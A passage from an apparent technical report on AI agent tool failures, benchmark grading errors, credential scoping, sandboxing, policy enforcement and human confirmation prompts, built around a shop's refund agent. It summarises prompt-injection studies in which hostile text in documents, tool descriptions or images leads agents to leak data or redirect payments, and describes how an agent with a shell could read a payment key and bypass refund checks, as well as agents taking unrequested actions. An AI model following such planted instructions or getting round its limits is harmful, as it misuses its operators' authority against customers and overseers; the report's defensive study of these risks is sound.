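| GPT-5.4 | 18.5% | 77.0% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% | 78.5% | 75% |

The last column compares the two failure rates. With Opus 4.6, for example, 83.9% of tasks failed with the ready-made tools and 20.9% failed in the terminal, a reduction of 75%.

In one task, two agents had to order an iPad. The agent with ready-made tools found it in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it opened a support ticket instead and failed. The terminal agent placed the order after working around several errors, including wrong addresses and badly formatted requests.

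Missing tools explain only part of the gap. On tasks that every kind of agent could in principle complete, agents with ready-made tools still did worse, because the tools restricted which fields they could set and which searches they could run. Replacing the 83 tools with one general tool that could send any request to the platform closed nearly the whole gap. On ERPNext, a business-management program whose server offered seven general tools, agents using those tools came much closer to matching agents that used a terminal.

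So tools can cause most task failures even if their code has no bugs. This result comes from servers that the researchers deliberately left unchanged. A shop that writes its own refund tools should have fewer gaps in them, and it would also have good reasons not to give its refund agent a terminal.

Names can also mislead an agent. According to notes the terminal agent wrote for itself, setting ERPNext's `so_required` field to 1 allows invoices without a sales order, the opposite of what the name suggests. A model that relied on the name would reasonably choose the wrong value.

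Offering too many tools seems to do less damage. In a smaller test with four models, Liu and colleagues increased the number of tools available in OfficePrism from 158 to 898. Accuracy fell by 5.1 percentage points when the prompt contained every definition and by 3.1 points when the agent had to search for tools. The host program, a source of failure separate from the model and the tools, made a larger difference. Scores typically varied by 8.6 points across five hosts with the same model, tasks and tools.

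### Benchmarks start with working tools

A strong objection to most of this evidence is that benchmarks undercount tool bugs. People who build benchmarks want to compare models, so they make sure the tools work before the test begins.

For MCP-Atlas, experts first carried out a correct solution to every task with the real tools. Each server runs a fixed version of its software and restarts between tasks. The servers still contact live services, so agents encounter usage limits and temporary errors, but the experts would have noticed a tool that consistently failed on a task before any model attempted it. OfficePrism runs each reference solution in advance and rejects the task if any call fails. It also creates a new database for every attempt.

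OfficePrism's scoring hides some bugs too, because it runs the reference calls and the agent's calls through the same tools and then compares the resulting databases. If a refund tool paid 40 cents instead of $40, both databases would show 40 cents, and the agent would pass.

In *STAGE-Claw*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 40 tasks involving real calendars, email, notes and reminders. They rebuilt each starting environment twice to check that it came out the same, and they count a run towards a model's score only if the environment was set up correctly.

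All of this makes for a fairer comparison of models, but it also removes many tool faults. A fixed, tested installation has few of the setup problems that are common in bug reports for MCP servers. The shop's tools don't restart from a known state before each customer, its payment service can change a rule overnight, and a password can expire. Experiments that break tools on purpose put faults back in, but the researchers decide how often they occur, so the results can't show how often tools cause failures in ordinary use.

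### How reliable are the labels?

A better study would take failures from ordinary use and record separately whether each came from the model, the tool, the environment or the grader. Labels in existing studies can be misleading. Liang and colleagues report "Tool Failure" in 95.4% of the runs that didn't pass, but they use the term for cases in which the agent made an incomplete change, sent it to the wrong place or didn't make it at all. A run can also have several labels. The figure mostly describes what agents did with their tools and provides little evidence about bugs in the tools' code.

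Raj and colleagues separate the possible sources of a fault. They collected 50 failed runs from a wide range of benchmarks, and people labelled the root cause of each one. The records had a median length of 286,000 tokens, so the researchers tested whether a language model could do the labelling.

On its first pass, Claude Opus 4.8 found only 5% of the defects in the benchmark rather than the agent, such as a failed service or a grader that didn't match the instructions. The researchers then told it to treat its first answer as untested and work through the record again, and it found 50%. None of its reports of such defects was wrong. Its usual mistake was to miss the defect and attribute the failure to something else.

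In one case, an agent had to schedule an event, email a friend about it and respond to the friend's answer. The agent finished without receiving one. The judge first blamed the model for giving up too soon, because the wait had lasted about three real seconds. When it later opened the settings file and the program's log, it found that the agent had waited a full three minutes of simulated time and that the environment had never delivered an answer.

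Those percentages also give a rough idea of how common such defects were. If the first pass found one defect and that was 5% of the total, there were about 20 among the 50 failures. That count includes faulty graders and instructions as well as faulty services, and 50 runs assembled to test diagnosis can't give a general rate. But it suggests that an automated judge can attribute to models many failures they didn't cause, especially when, as in MCP-Atlas, it has no other option.

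Benchmarks sometimes record successful runs as failures. In a July 2026 audit, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues), three experts reviewed 496 complete runs from four tool-calling benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict in 92 of them (18.5%).

| Benchmark | Runs reviewed | Verdicts the experts disagreed with |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
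| MCP-Atlas | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL, version 4 | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench, which uses a language model as judge | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

Benchmark tests can wrongly fail an agent or wrongly pass one. In one τ²-Bench task, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining flights would cost. The agent made all the right changes and correctly answered $708, but it failed the test because its answer didn't contain "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another task, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without calling the return tool. The agent passed because the test's expected result was an unchanged database.

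When a good run is marked as a failure, whoever sorts the failures has to assign it a cause, even though neither the model nor the tool caused it. A bad run marked as a pass can hide a model's mistake or a tool that silently did nothing. In τ²-Bench, eight of the 11 grading errors were good runs marked as failures. The direction of the errors matters a good deal for MCP-Atlas because its models failed only about 35% of their tasks on average, so wrong verdicts on 13.5% of runs could noticeably change the share of failures assigned to each cause.

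Vaghasiya and colleagues also present their own benchmark, for which they report 95.5% agreement with experts, so they have some interest in finding fault with other benchmarks. They tested only one model on each of the four benchmarks. Still, anyone can check the arithmetic in the $708 example, and the official verdict is hard to defend.

### How the share changes as models improve

Even with perfect labels, the share of failures that tools cause wouldn't be a fixed fact about agents. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that each call has a probability *m* of a model error and a probability *t* of a tool fault, that these are independent, and that any error ruins the task. The share of first failures that tools cause is then approximately

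$$\frac{t}{m+t}$$

and the probability that a task with *n* calls succeeds is

$$\left[(1-m)(1-t)\right]^n$$

The table applies these formulas to a task with 20 calls.

| Model errors per call | Tool faults per call | First failures caused by tools | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.2% | 0.5% | 71% | 87% |
| 0.2% | 0.05% | 20% | 95% |

An agent's model might cause 80% of its failures and its tools the other 20%. If a new model makes a tenth as many errors, tools will cause most of the remaining failures, even though nobody has added a bug and far more tasks succeed. If the developers then remove nine-tenths of the tool faults, the tools' share drops back to 20%. An agent with poor tools and a poor model can therefore have the same share of tool failures as one with good tools and a good model.

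The same bugs also cause slightly more tasks to fail after the model improves. Out of 1,000 tasks, tool bugs are the first cause of failure in about 80 with the older model and just over 90 with the better one, because fewer tasks fail before they reach a bug.

Tools cause more than half of the failures whenever *t* is larger than *m*. People who disagree about tool bugs may therefore both be right about their own systems. Most failures will be tool faults for a team with a strong model and hastily written tools, but not for a team with a small model and well-tested tools.

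Real faults are more complicated than this. Agents recover from many errors, which lowers the failure rate from both model errors and tool bugs. Tool bugs also aren't spread evenly across calls. The code that pays 40 cents gets every refund wrong but doesn't affect questions about opening hours. For a shop with that bug, *t* is 100% for the refund tool, and improving the model wouldn't fix any refunds.

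### Defects, failed tasks and harm

Evidence on the defects that developers find doesn't show that tool bugs cause most failures in agents as a whole. In the Stack Overflow posts about agent bugs, tools were the second most common source, after the agent's central code. Studies of MCP servers find mostly tool-side faults, but only because they cover tool-side software. Neither kind of study can count the model's errors properly, since developers can't report and fix a tendency to pick the wrong order the way they can a faulty line of code.

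When the tools are tested and suited to the job, the model probably causes more failed tasks than the tools do. OfficePrism is the clearest case because it compared the agent's calls with a solution known to work. Tools that don't suit the job can cause more failures than the model, as the 83 ServiceNow tools did, but the problem there was mainly what the tools left out. None of these studies measures how often coding errors in tools cause failures in everyday use. A shop can measure this by sampling failed conversations, finding the first wrong step in each, and comparing the tool's result with the payment record.

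The benchmarks are least informative about harm, because they score harmless and expensive failures the same. An agent that stops early gets zero, and so does one that refunds a stranger. Bechard and colleagues' tests check for the requested change but not for other changes the agent made, although a separate review of their agents' requests found that unintended changes were rare.

A rare fault can also do more damage than a common one. Suppose the shop owes 1,000 customers $40 each. If the model sends 1% of the refunds to the wrong person, the shop has misdirected $400. If the code pays everyone 40 cents, it underpays them by $39,600 in total. The model would cause the larger loss if the developers caught the bug after the first refund, or if the model could issue refunds of any size. The harm depends on how long a fault goes unnoticed and how much a single call can do, and accident reports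 are better evidence of both than benchmark scores.

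## Whose authority does a tool call use, and how can it be narrowed?

The harm a single tool call can do depends on its authority, meaning what the call can change or read. A language model has no authority of its own. When it requests a $40 refund, the code behind `issue_refund` contacts the payment service with a credential, such as a secret key, and the service accepts or rejects the request based on that credential. The service can't distinguish a refund requested by a model from one requested by a script or the shop's owner.

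### Where the credentials come from

In the simplest version of the shop's system, the payment key is stored in the support software's settings, so every refund uses the host's authority. With MCP, the credential can instead belong to the tool's server or to the user. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says that a server running as a local program should take its credentials from its environment, the values that the operating system gives a program when it starts. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that local servers run with the same privileges as the program that launched them. If the support software can read the customer database, a local weather server that it launches probably can too.

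For servers on the internet, MCP uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access without sharing a password. The client first sends a request without a credential. The server refuses it and can list the scopes (named rights such as `refunds:write`) that it requires. The user logs in and approves the scopes in a browser, and an authorization server then issues an access token, a temporary credential that the client attaches to later requests. Authorization is optional in MCP, so some servers may accept calls from anyone who can reach them.

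Each token is valid for one MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from passing that token to another service, so the payment company's MCP server needs a second token for the payment system behind it. If servers forwarded tokens, a client could use the same token directly with the payment system and bypass the MCP server's limits.

The two tokens can carry different rights. A customer's token might cover only her own orders, while the server's token allows refunds to anyone. Narrowing the customer's token doesn't limit the server's token, and only the server's code keeps a request within the customer's rights.

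### Shared accounts and delegated access

Many agents use a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The shop would give its agent one payment key for all conversations, and that key could refund any order. This is easy to set up, but if the model writes order number 4821 instead of 4812, the key also permits that refund. The payment service records the same account for every refund, so the shop needs its own log to find out which conversation led to which refund.

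With delegated access, a user gives the agent some of their own rights. If a customer logs in and the agent looks up orders with her token, the order system can block access to anyone else's orders, even if the model supplies another customer's order number.

However, delegation can't cover the whole refund. A customer can let an agent see her orders, but she can't authorize it to pay her from the shop's account because she has no right to do that herself. `look_up_order` can therefore use the customer's authority, but `issue_refund` has to use the shop's, limited by the customer's identity. An employee could delegate the right to issue refunds, but a manager who shares all of her access may give the agent as much power as the service account had.

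### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a protected directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the debugging output file, and the compiler overwrote it.

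The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. It held authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and had no way to specify which one applied to each file. Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging notes was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler an extra right, so nobody could have found the problem by reading that code alone.

The refund agent is in the same position. It holds the shop's right to pay refunds and acts on text from people who don't have that right. The text may come from the customer in the conversation, or from an attached document, a web page or a note on an order. A model can't reliably tell text from these other sources apart from its user's instructions. If a document contains an instruction to refund a different order and the model follows it, the payment service receives a valid request with the shop's key, and the document's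 author has used the shop's authority without having a credential.

Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, measured how often this kind of attack works. They tested four models on simulated email, document and cryptocurrency tasks, with hostile content in tool descriptions, malicious servers or images. In 31.9% of 2,579 completed runs, protected data reached the attacker or the agent took an unauthorised action. Attacks through images had the highest success rate, 38.7%, which matters for a shop that asks customers for photographs of broken goods. The researchers designed the attacks, so the figures don't show how often agents meet them in ordinary use.

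The danger depends on the combination of tools as well as on each tool. Willison uses "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The Model Context Protocol maintainers point out in a post on tool labels that users often combine tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the whole session. A tool that searches email may be harmless until the user adds a server that can post to the web.

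Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a thing and carries the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for one output file, and the compiler would never look up a file by name. The earlier `submit_refund()` tool, which has no parameters, is close to this because the model can't name a different order.

Most tools still take names rather than capabilities. The Model Context Protocol specification describes even a handle, the identifier a server returns for use in later calls, as "a name, not a capability". It advises servers with logins to check the caller's rights to the handle on every call. A server without logins can't check this, so anyone who has the handle can use it. Such a handle should be impossible to guess and should expire.

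### Four limits for the refund agent

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the rights its task requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed it among their design principles for protecting computer systems in 1975. Permission scoping applies it to a particular agent by restricting the resources, operations, amounts and time that its authority covers. The shop could set four limits:

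- The agent can read and refund only the orders of the customer in the current conversation.
- A single refund can't exceed $50.
- A customer can't receive more than $200 in refunds in a day.
- The agent's credential expires when the conversation ends.

The table shows what these limits do to nine wrong or faulty refunds.

| What happens | Which limit stops it? |
|---|---|
| The agent refunds $40 on another customer's order | Only this customer's orders |
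| It requests $4,000 on order 4812 | $50 per refund |
| It requests a fifth $50 refund for the same customer in one day | $200 a day |
| Someone uses a copied credential the next morning | Expiry |
| The agent refunds $40 on the wrong one of the customer's own orders | None |
| It refunds $40 to a customer who wanted an exchange | None |
| It pays $15 for the same mug twice after a timeout | None |
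| It splits a forbidden $150 refund into three of $50 | None |
| The tool's code turns a $40 refund into 40 cents | None |

A refund call for the wrong order passes because it meets every limit. The money reaches the right person, but the shop's records still list the broken order as unrefunded, so another conversation could lead to a second payment for it.

If the limits work, the agent can wrongly pay out at most $200 per customer per day, however many bad calls the model writes. But a fault that affects 1,000 customers could still cost $200,000 in a day, so the shop also needs a cap on the total.

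The limits also block some legitimate refunds. If a customer's $80 lamp arrives broken, an employee has to handle the refund because the agent can't issue it alone. Before setting the limit, the shop can estimate how often this will happen by counting last year's refunds above $50.

### Where to enforce each limit

A limit in the prompt or a tool's description is only a request to the model. Models usually follow such requests, but they can misread them or follow a hidden instruction instead. Hao and Tan list six common mistakes, including putting rules in tool descriptions and relying on the agent to restrict itself when the server should check its inputs.

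A limit in the host's code applies no matter what the model writes, but only to calls that pass through that host. If the shop later connects a second application to the same refund server, it has to add the limit to that application too. A limit in the server covers every application that uses the server. A limit attached to the credential covers every request made with that credential, including those from a script that bypasses both the host and the server.

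The shop should therefore enforce each limit as close to the payment as it can, but credentials are often too coarse. A scope such as `refunds:write` grants the right to issue refunds without stating an amount or a customer. The Model Context Protocol guidance lists it as a common mistake to treat the scopes in a token as sufficient without further checks in the server. For the shop, those checks might look like this:

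```python
def issue_refund(caller, order_id, item_id, amount_usd):
    order = orders.get(order_id)
    if order is None or order.customer_id != caller.customer_id:
        return failure("order_not_found", money_moved=False)

    amount_cents = round(amount_usd * 100)
    if not 0 < amount_cents <= 5_000:
        return failure("amount_not_allowed", money_moved=False)

    key = f"refund:{order_id}:{item_id}"
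    if not daily_total.reserve(caller.customer_id, key,
                               amount_cents, limit=20_000):
        return failure("daily_limit_reached", money_moved=False)

    return refund_item(order_id, item_id, amount_cents)
```

The model supplies the order, the item and the amount, but the server fills in `caller` from the customer's verified login. If `customer_id` were one of the model's arguments, the first check would be useless, because the model could supply another customer's order number along with that customer's ID. The function returns the same error for a missing order and for someone else's order, so the agent can't use the error to find out which order numbers exist.

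The shop's code checks the $50 limit after converting the amount to cents. If it checked the model's argument instead and later code multiplied by 100 twice, a $40 call would pass and become a request for $4,000. A limit in the payment service would be even safer, because it would also catch mistakes the shop's code makes after its own check.

The daily limit needs a single record that every refund updates. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, successive requests can go to different copies of a server, according to the Model Context Protocol announcement. A copy that counts refunds in its own memory will miss those handled by other copies. Suppose a customer has already received $160 and two $40 requests arrive together. If both read the total before either changes it, both pass and the customer ends up with $240. The `reserve` function therefore has to check the total and add to it in one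 step. It also takes the refund's key, so that a retry doesn't count twice.

The last limit, expiry, takes extra work to enforce. MCP keeps no sessions, so closing the chat doesn't by itself end the agent's access. The shop can approximate the rule with a token that lasts a few minutes, or its host can cancel the token when the conversation ends. Some clients also hold a refresh token, which they can use to get new access tokens without another login. If the host keeps the refresh token, the agent's access continues after the conversation ends.

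These restrictions fail if the agent has another route to the payment service. Suppose the shop removes `issue_refund` but leaves the agent a shell, with the payment key in an environment variable. The model can write a command that reads the key and contacts the payment service directly, so the agent still has the authority to pay refunds, without any of the checks in `issue_refund`. The shop has to remove the shell or keep the key where the shell can't read it, for example by giving it only to a separate refund server.

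### What MCP's scopes and labels can do

Scopes let a server give callers different permissions. An MCP server can also use them to decide which tools to list, so a client that can only read orders may not be shown `issue_refund`. This prevents the model from making some wrong choices. The server still has to check each call, because a client can request a tool that wasn't listed.

How well scopes limit access depends on both the server's developers, who define them, and the user, who approves them. A server that offers only one scope, "full access", gives the user nothing narrower to approve. The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends starting with low-risk read access and asking for more when the agent first attempts a privileged operation. It also warns that users decline requests that list too many scopes.

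Tool labels in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), such as "read-only" and "destructive", don't change what a tool is permitted to do, but a host can enforce its own rules based on labels from a trusted server. For example, it could block tools that reach outside systems once the agent has read private data. In March 2026, MCP's maintainers wrote that no MCP client yet let users filter tools by these labels. The nearest equivalent in real use was a read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17% of that server's users had turned on. Some of the others need to make changes, but the low figure suggests that many people leave an agent with its default permissions.

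### Sandboxes and AgentBound

A sandbox restricts which files and networks a program can reach. The operating system enforces the restriction, or a container does so by isolating the program from the rest of the machine. The restriction doesn't depend on the program's cooperation, so it also works on a server with hidden malicious code.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes such a sandbox for MCP servers. Each server comes with a manifest, a short file that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or contacting the internet. When the server starts, the user approves specific permissions within those categories, such as one folder and one web address, and AgentBound runs the server in a container that allows only those. For the payment company's server, the only web address allowed would be the payment system's.

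In tests against malicious servers from two public collections, AgentBound blocked nine attacks. One server pretended to provide map data but contacted a different address, and the container blocked the connection. Attacks that used only permitted access got through. In one, the description of a harmless-looking time server contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers that the agent made through another server. That other server had permission to make transfers, so the sandbox allowed them. In the shop, AgentBound would also allow a $4,000 refund, because the request goes to the permitted address. AgentBound controls which resources a server can reach, so it can't enforce the $50 limit, which depends on what the request contains.

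A language model drafts each manifest from the server's code, and the server's developers are supposed to correct it. Bühler and colleagues sent drafts to the maintainers of 96 popular servers. About three-quarters didn't reply. Maintainers accepted 17 of the 21 drafts that got a verdict, which gives the study's headline accuracy of 80.9%. The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and 28 of the drafts matched them exactly. The other 20 had 29 differences in total, and in 23 of these the draft left out something the handwritten manifest included.

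Such an omission would stop a legitimate server from doing part of its job until someone fixed the manifest. The study doesn't test how many ordinary tasks would fail as a result. The container added little delay, at most about 0.4 seconds when a server started and less than a thousandth of a second per operation.

The drafts also give an idea of how much access popular servers need. Among 296 of them, the model's manifests listed the following:

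| Access | Share of servers that need it |
|---|---|
| Contact other computers | 83.1% |
| Read environment variables, which often hold keys | 79.6% |
| Read files | 74.1% |
| Write files | 49.3% |

These figures describe the access the code requires, but a local server without a sandbox gets far more. It can usually write wherever its user can, although by this count about half of the servers don't need to write files at all. Most servers need both the internet and environment variables. For them, a general network permission isn't a useful limit, so restricting their network access depends mostly on the list of permitted addresses.

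### Progent's rules for individual calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put the limits on the calls themselves. Progent sits between the agent and its tools and compares every call with a list of rules about tool names and arguments. It blocks any call that no rule allows. A policy for the broken order could contain these rules, written here in simplified form:

```text
allow  look_up_order  when order_id in ["4812", "4820"]
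allow  issue_refund   when order_id == "4812" and amount_usd <= 40
```

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything that an attacker could have changed. As the agent learns more, the model can propose a new policy, and ordinary software checks whether the change widens the agent's rights. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a change from *P* to *P′* takes effect automatically only if

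$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

that is, if the new policy allows nothing that the old one forbade. Lowering the maximum refund from $40 to $15 meets this condition. Raising it to $60 doesn't, because the new policy would allow a $50 refund that the old one blocked. Progent uses a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, to search for such a call. If the solver finds one, the change needs approval. A hidden instruction may still mislead the model that writes the policy, but the check stops that model from quietly giving the agent new rights.

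The researchers tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks whose tool results contained hostile instructions. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, messaging, travel and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. Both tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, as the agent and to write the policies. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most attacks even without Progent, and Progent reduced the success rate against it from 6.8% to 0.5%.

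In the main tests, the researchers had the system approve every wider policy automatically, to imitate a careless user. The check on widening therefore had no effect on those results, which came from the content of the policies. The first policy, with no later changes, cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every request to widen it, no attacks succeeded.

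Progent caused little or no drop in the agents' completion of ordinary tasks. This may be partly because the policies in the AgentDojo tests allowed free use of non-sensitive read-only tools and mostly restricted actions. A simpler defence, which removed whole tools before the task began, prevented more legitimate work and also let more attacks through. If a task needs `issue_refund`, removing the tool makes the task impossible, and keeping it without limits allows a refund of any size, but a rule about the tool's arguments can allow the refund while limiting its amount.

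Most of the attacks that succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, so the policy writer allowed them. Rules written by people who knew which tools to trust blocked them all. However, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on hand-written policies, which are prone to error. It also warns that a hostile tool result could cause a policy update to loosen the limits. The check on wider policies answers this second criticism only if someone reviews the requests. Slightly more attacks succeeded with automatic approval than with automatic refusal.

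Progent also assumes that the user is honest. That is reasonable for a personal assistant, whose user has no motive to attack their own accounts. But the shop's agent takes requests from customers, and a policy based on the message "refund me $4,000" might allow the refund. The shop therefore needs its own fixed rules, which Progent supports and applies before the task's rules.

Their wording matters. When a fixed rule neither allows nor forbids a call, Progent goes on to the task's rules. A fixed rule that allows refunds up to $50 would leave a $4,000 refund undecided, and the task's policy could then permit it. The shop has to write the limit as a prohibition:

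```text
forbid issue_refund   when amount_usd > 50
```

### Do narrow rights make agents useless?

Developers often give agents broad rights because they can't predict what a task will require. In an example from Progent, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The agent learns only after opening the email that it has to read other messages and post a summary to the messaging service Slack. A policy based only on the user's request would let the agent find the list but block the tasks on it.

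The ServiceNow tests by Bechard and colleagues, in which agents did far better with a terminal than with ready-made tools, also seem to support this objection. But an agent's rights can be narrowed without narrowing its tools. An agent can use a very general tool, such as one that sends any request to a company's platform, through an account that can change only a few kinds of record. It can then choose how to do a task but can't change other records, such as payroll.

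An agent can request rights as it works, which helps when its needs can't be foreseen. In MCP, a server can refuse a call with an error that identifies the missing scope. The client can then request a new token and try again. Under the specification, a client acting for a user should attempt this, while one acting for itself may give up. For example, an agent could start with permission to read orders and gain permission to issue refunds only when a customer needs one.

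This procedure tends to widen access as a conversation goes on. The client should request its earlier scopes along with the new one, so that it doesn't lose rights it may need again. After a long conversation, the agent may be able to read orders, pay refunds and change addresses, although its current step needs only one of these. A hidden instruction can therefore do more damage late in the conversation than at the beginning. The shop can limit this build-up by starting each conversation with a new token that carries only basic rights. Access can also be broad from the start, because the client requests every scope the server advertises if the server doesn't state which ones are needed initially.

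Policies written for each task adapt more precisely because they can narrow as well as widen. In Progent's example, once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy lets it send messages only to that user. Agents whose policy changes were approved automatically completed more ordinary tasks than agents that kept their first policy. Only 6% of the changes on AgentDojo widened the agent's rights, so a person who reviewed only those would see few requests, though they might not read them carefully.

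The refund agent hardly needs this flexibility. The shop knows before the first conversation that the agent will read orders and pay refunds, and it can pass the $80 lamp refund to an employee. A general assistant is harder to restrict, because the rights that make it useful are often the ones an attacker wants. To summarise someone's email and post the summary to Slack, it must read private messages and send text elsewhere. A leak can use the same tools, so a list of permitted tools can't block it without also blocking the task, but a rule about who may receive the message can.

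## When does asking a person to confirm an action prevent harm?

Even within its four limits, the refund agent can refund the wrong one of a customer's own orders or pay a customer who wanted an exchange. Confirmation requires a person to approve a specific call before it runs, and a person who knows what the customer asked for might catch these mistakes. How much harm it prevents depends on what the person sees, what they know and how many requests they have already answered that day.

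### How the host holds a call

The model writes a call to `issue_refund` as usual, but the host stores the call and shows it to a person instead of running it. If the person approves, the host runs the call. If the person refuses, the host returns the refusal to the model as the tool's result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which an agent pauses before a consequential action, gives a person structured information, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision.

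```python
def refund_with_confirmation(call):
    held = freeze(call)                      # this copy can't change
    order = orders.get(held.order_id)
    decision = ask_employee(refund_prompt(held, order))
    log.save(held, decision)
    if decision != "approve":
        return failure("not_approved", money_moved=False)
    return run(held)
```

Like the shop's refund limits, the confirmation step has to be enforced in code, because the model might not follow an instruction to ask first. If nobody answers the confirmation request, the host should refuse the call, which fits the advice in *Agentao* (2026), a design for agent software, to "fail closed when authority is ambiguous".

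The host must also build the confirmation prompt from the held call, because the model's summary can differ from that call. A model that has mixed up orders 4812 and 4821 may well write "refund for the broken order" above a call that names 4821. A hidden instruction in a document could also make the model write a reassuring summary. Finally, the call that runs must be the one the person saw. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recommend checking again if the arguments change after the review.

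### What a useful prompt shows

A prompt built from the model's summary might look like this:

```text
The assistant would like to process the customer's refund.

[Allow]   [Deny]
```

This one uses the call's arguments and the shop's own records:

```text
Refund $40.00 to the customer's card

Order 4812 was delivered last week and totaled $40.00, none of which has been refunded. The customer says, "Everything arrived broken. Can I have my money back?" A refund can't be reversed, because the shop would have to ask the customer for the money back.

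[Refund $40.00]   [Don't refund]
```

The second prompt shows the action, the order, the amount and whether the shop can reverse the payment. Reading the customer's words would help an employee notice that the customer had asked for an exchange, and the "Refunded" line would show any earlier refund.

The right person to ask depends on the question. The customer knows which order arrived broken and whether she wants money or a replacement, but an employee has to approve the refund because the customer has a reason to approve one that the shop doesn't owe her.

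Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of a confirmation prompt matters. They asked 80 volunteers to review requests from a simulated agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. The recipient and file name looked fine. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

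| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

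Showing people the exact arguments helped, but they still approved more than two-fifths of the harmful requests, partly because the evidence of harm was often in earlier steps. The extra benefit of stating the combined effect could be due to chance, since the 95% interval after adjustment ran from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to about 4 points more. The study used only correct statements, so it doesn't show what people do when a statement is wrong.

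### What a person can't judge from the prompt

The good prompt doesn't prevent the dollars-and-cents bug. The employee sees $40, checks it against the order and approves it. The tool's code then pays 40 cents. The prompt describes the call accurately, but the error happens after the approval.

Shell commands make this problem much worse because the prompt may show almost nothing about what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a prompt that was hard to interpret. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

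A person may also lack the knowledge or the time to judge an action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users must pursue their own goal while checking that each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe. It adds that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. For a large refund, the shop could have the employee enter the amount owed before seeing the agent's figure.

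### How carefully people read prompts

Researchers documented careless approval long before language-model agents existed. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell in which people accepted consent dialogs that resembled familiar ones without much thought. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permissions that apps requested at installation. But people don't ignore every warning, and Akhawe and Felt's 2013 study of browser warnings found that how well the warnings worked depended strongly on their design.

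Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. If 99% of commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The share of harmful commands that users stop is a better measure of whether the prompts prevent harm.

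Anthropic measured how often people refuse a dangerous command in a study with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one confirmation prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, which might explain a low rate overall but not why it fell as sessions went on. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the result to support its decision to replace most prompts with automatic review.

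Anthropic reports that users start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks turned off. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites another Anthropic study, in which users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for those with 750 sessions. Some of that increase may be justified, since experienced users may know better when the agent is reliable. But automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports of mishandled files.

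In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of these unrequested actions. About two-thirds refused a $25 airport lounge pass, but only 12% refused a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Some participants may have found the call helpful, so approving it was not necessarily a lapse of attention.

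| Study | Reviewers | Unwanted requests | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description only | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session | 14% |

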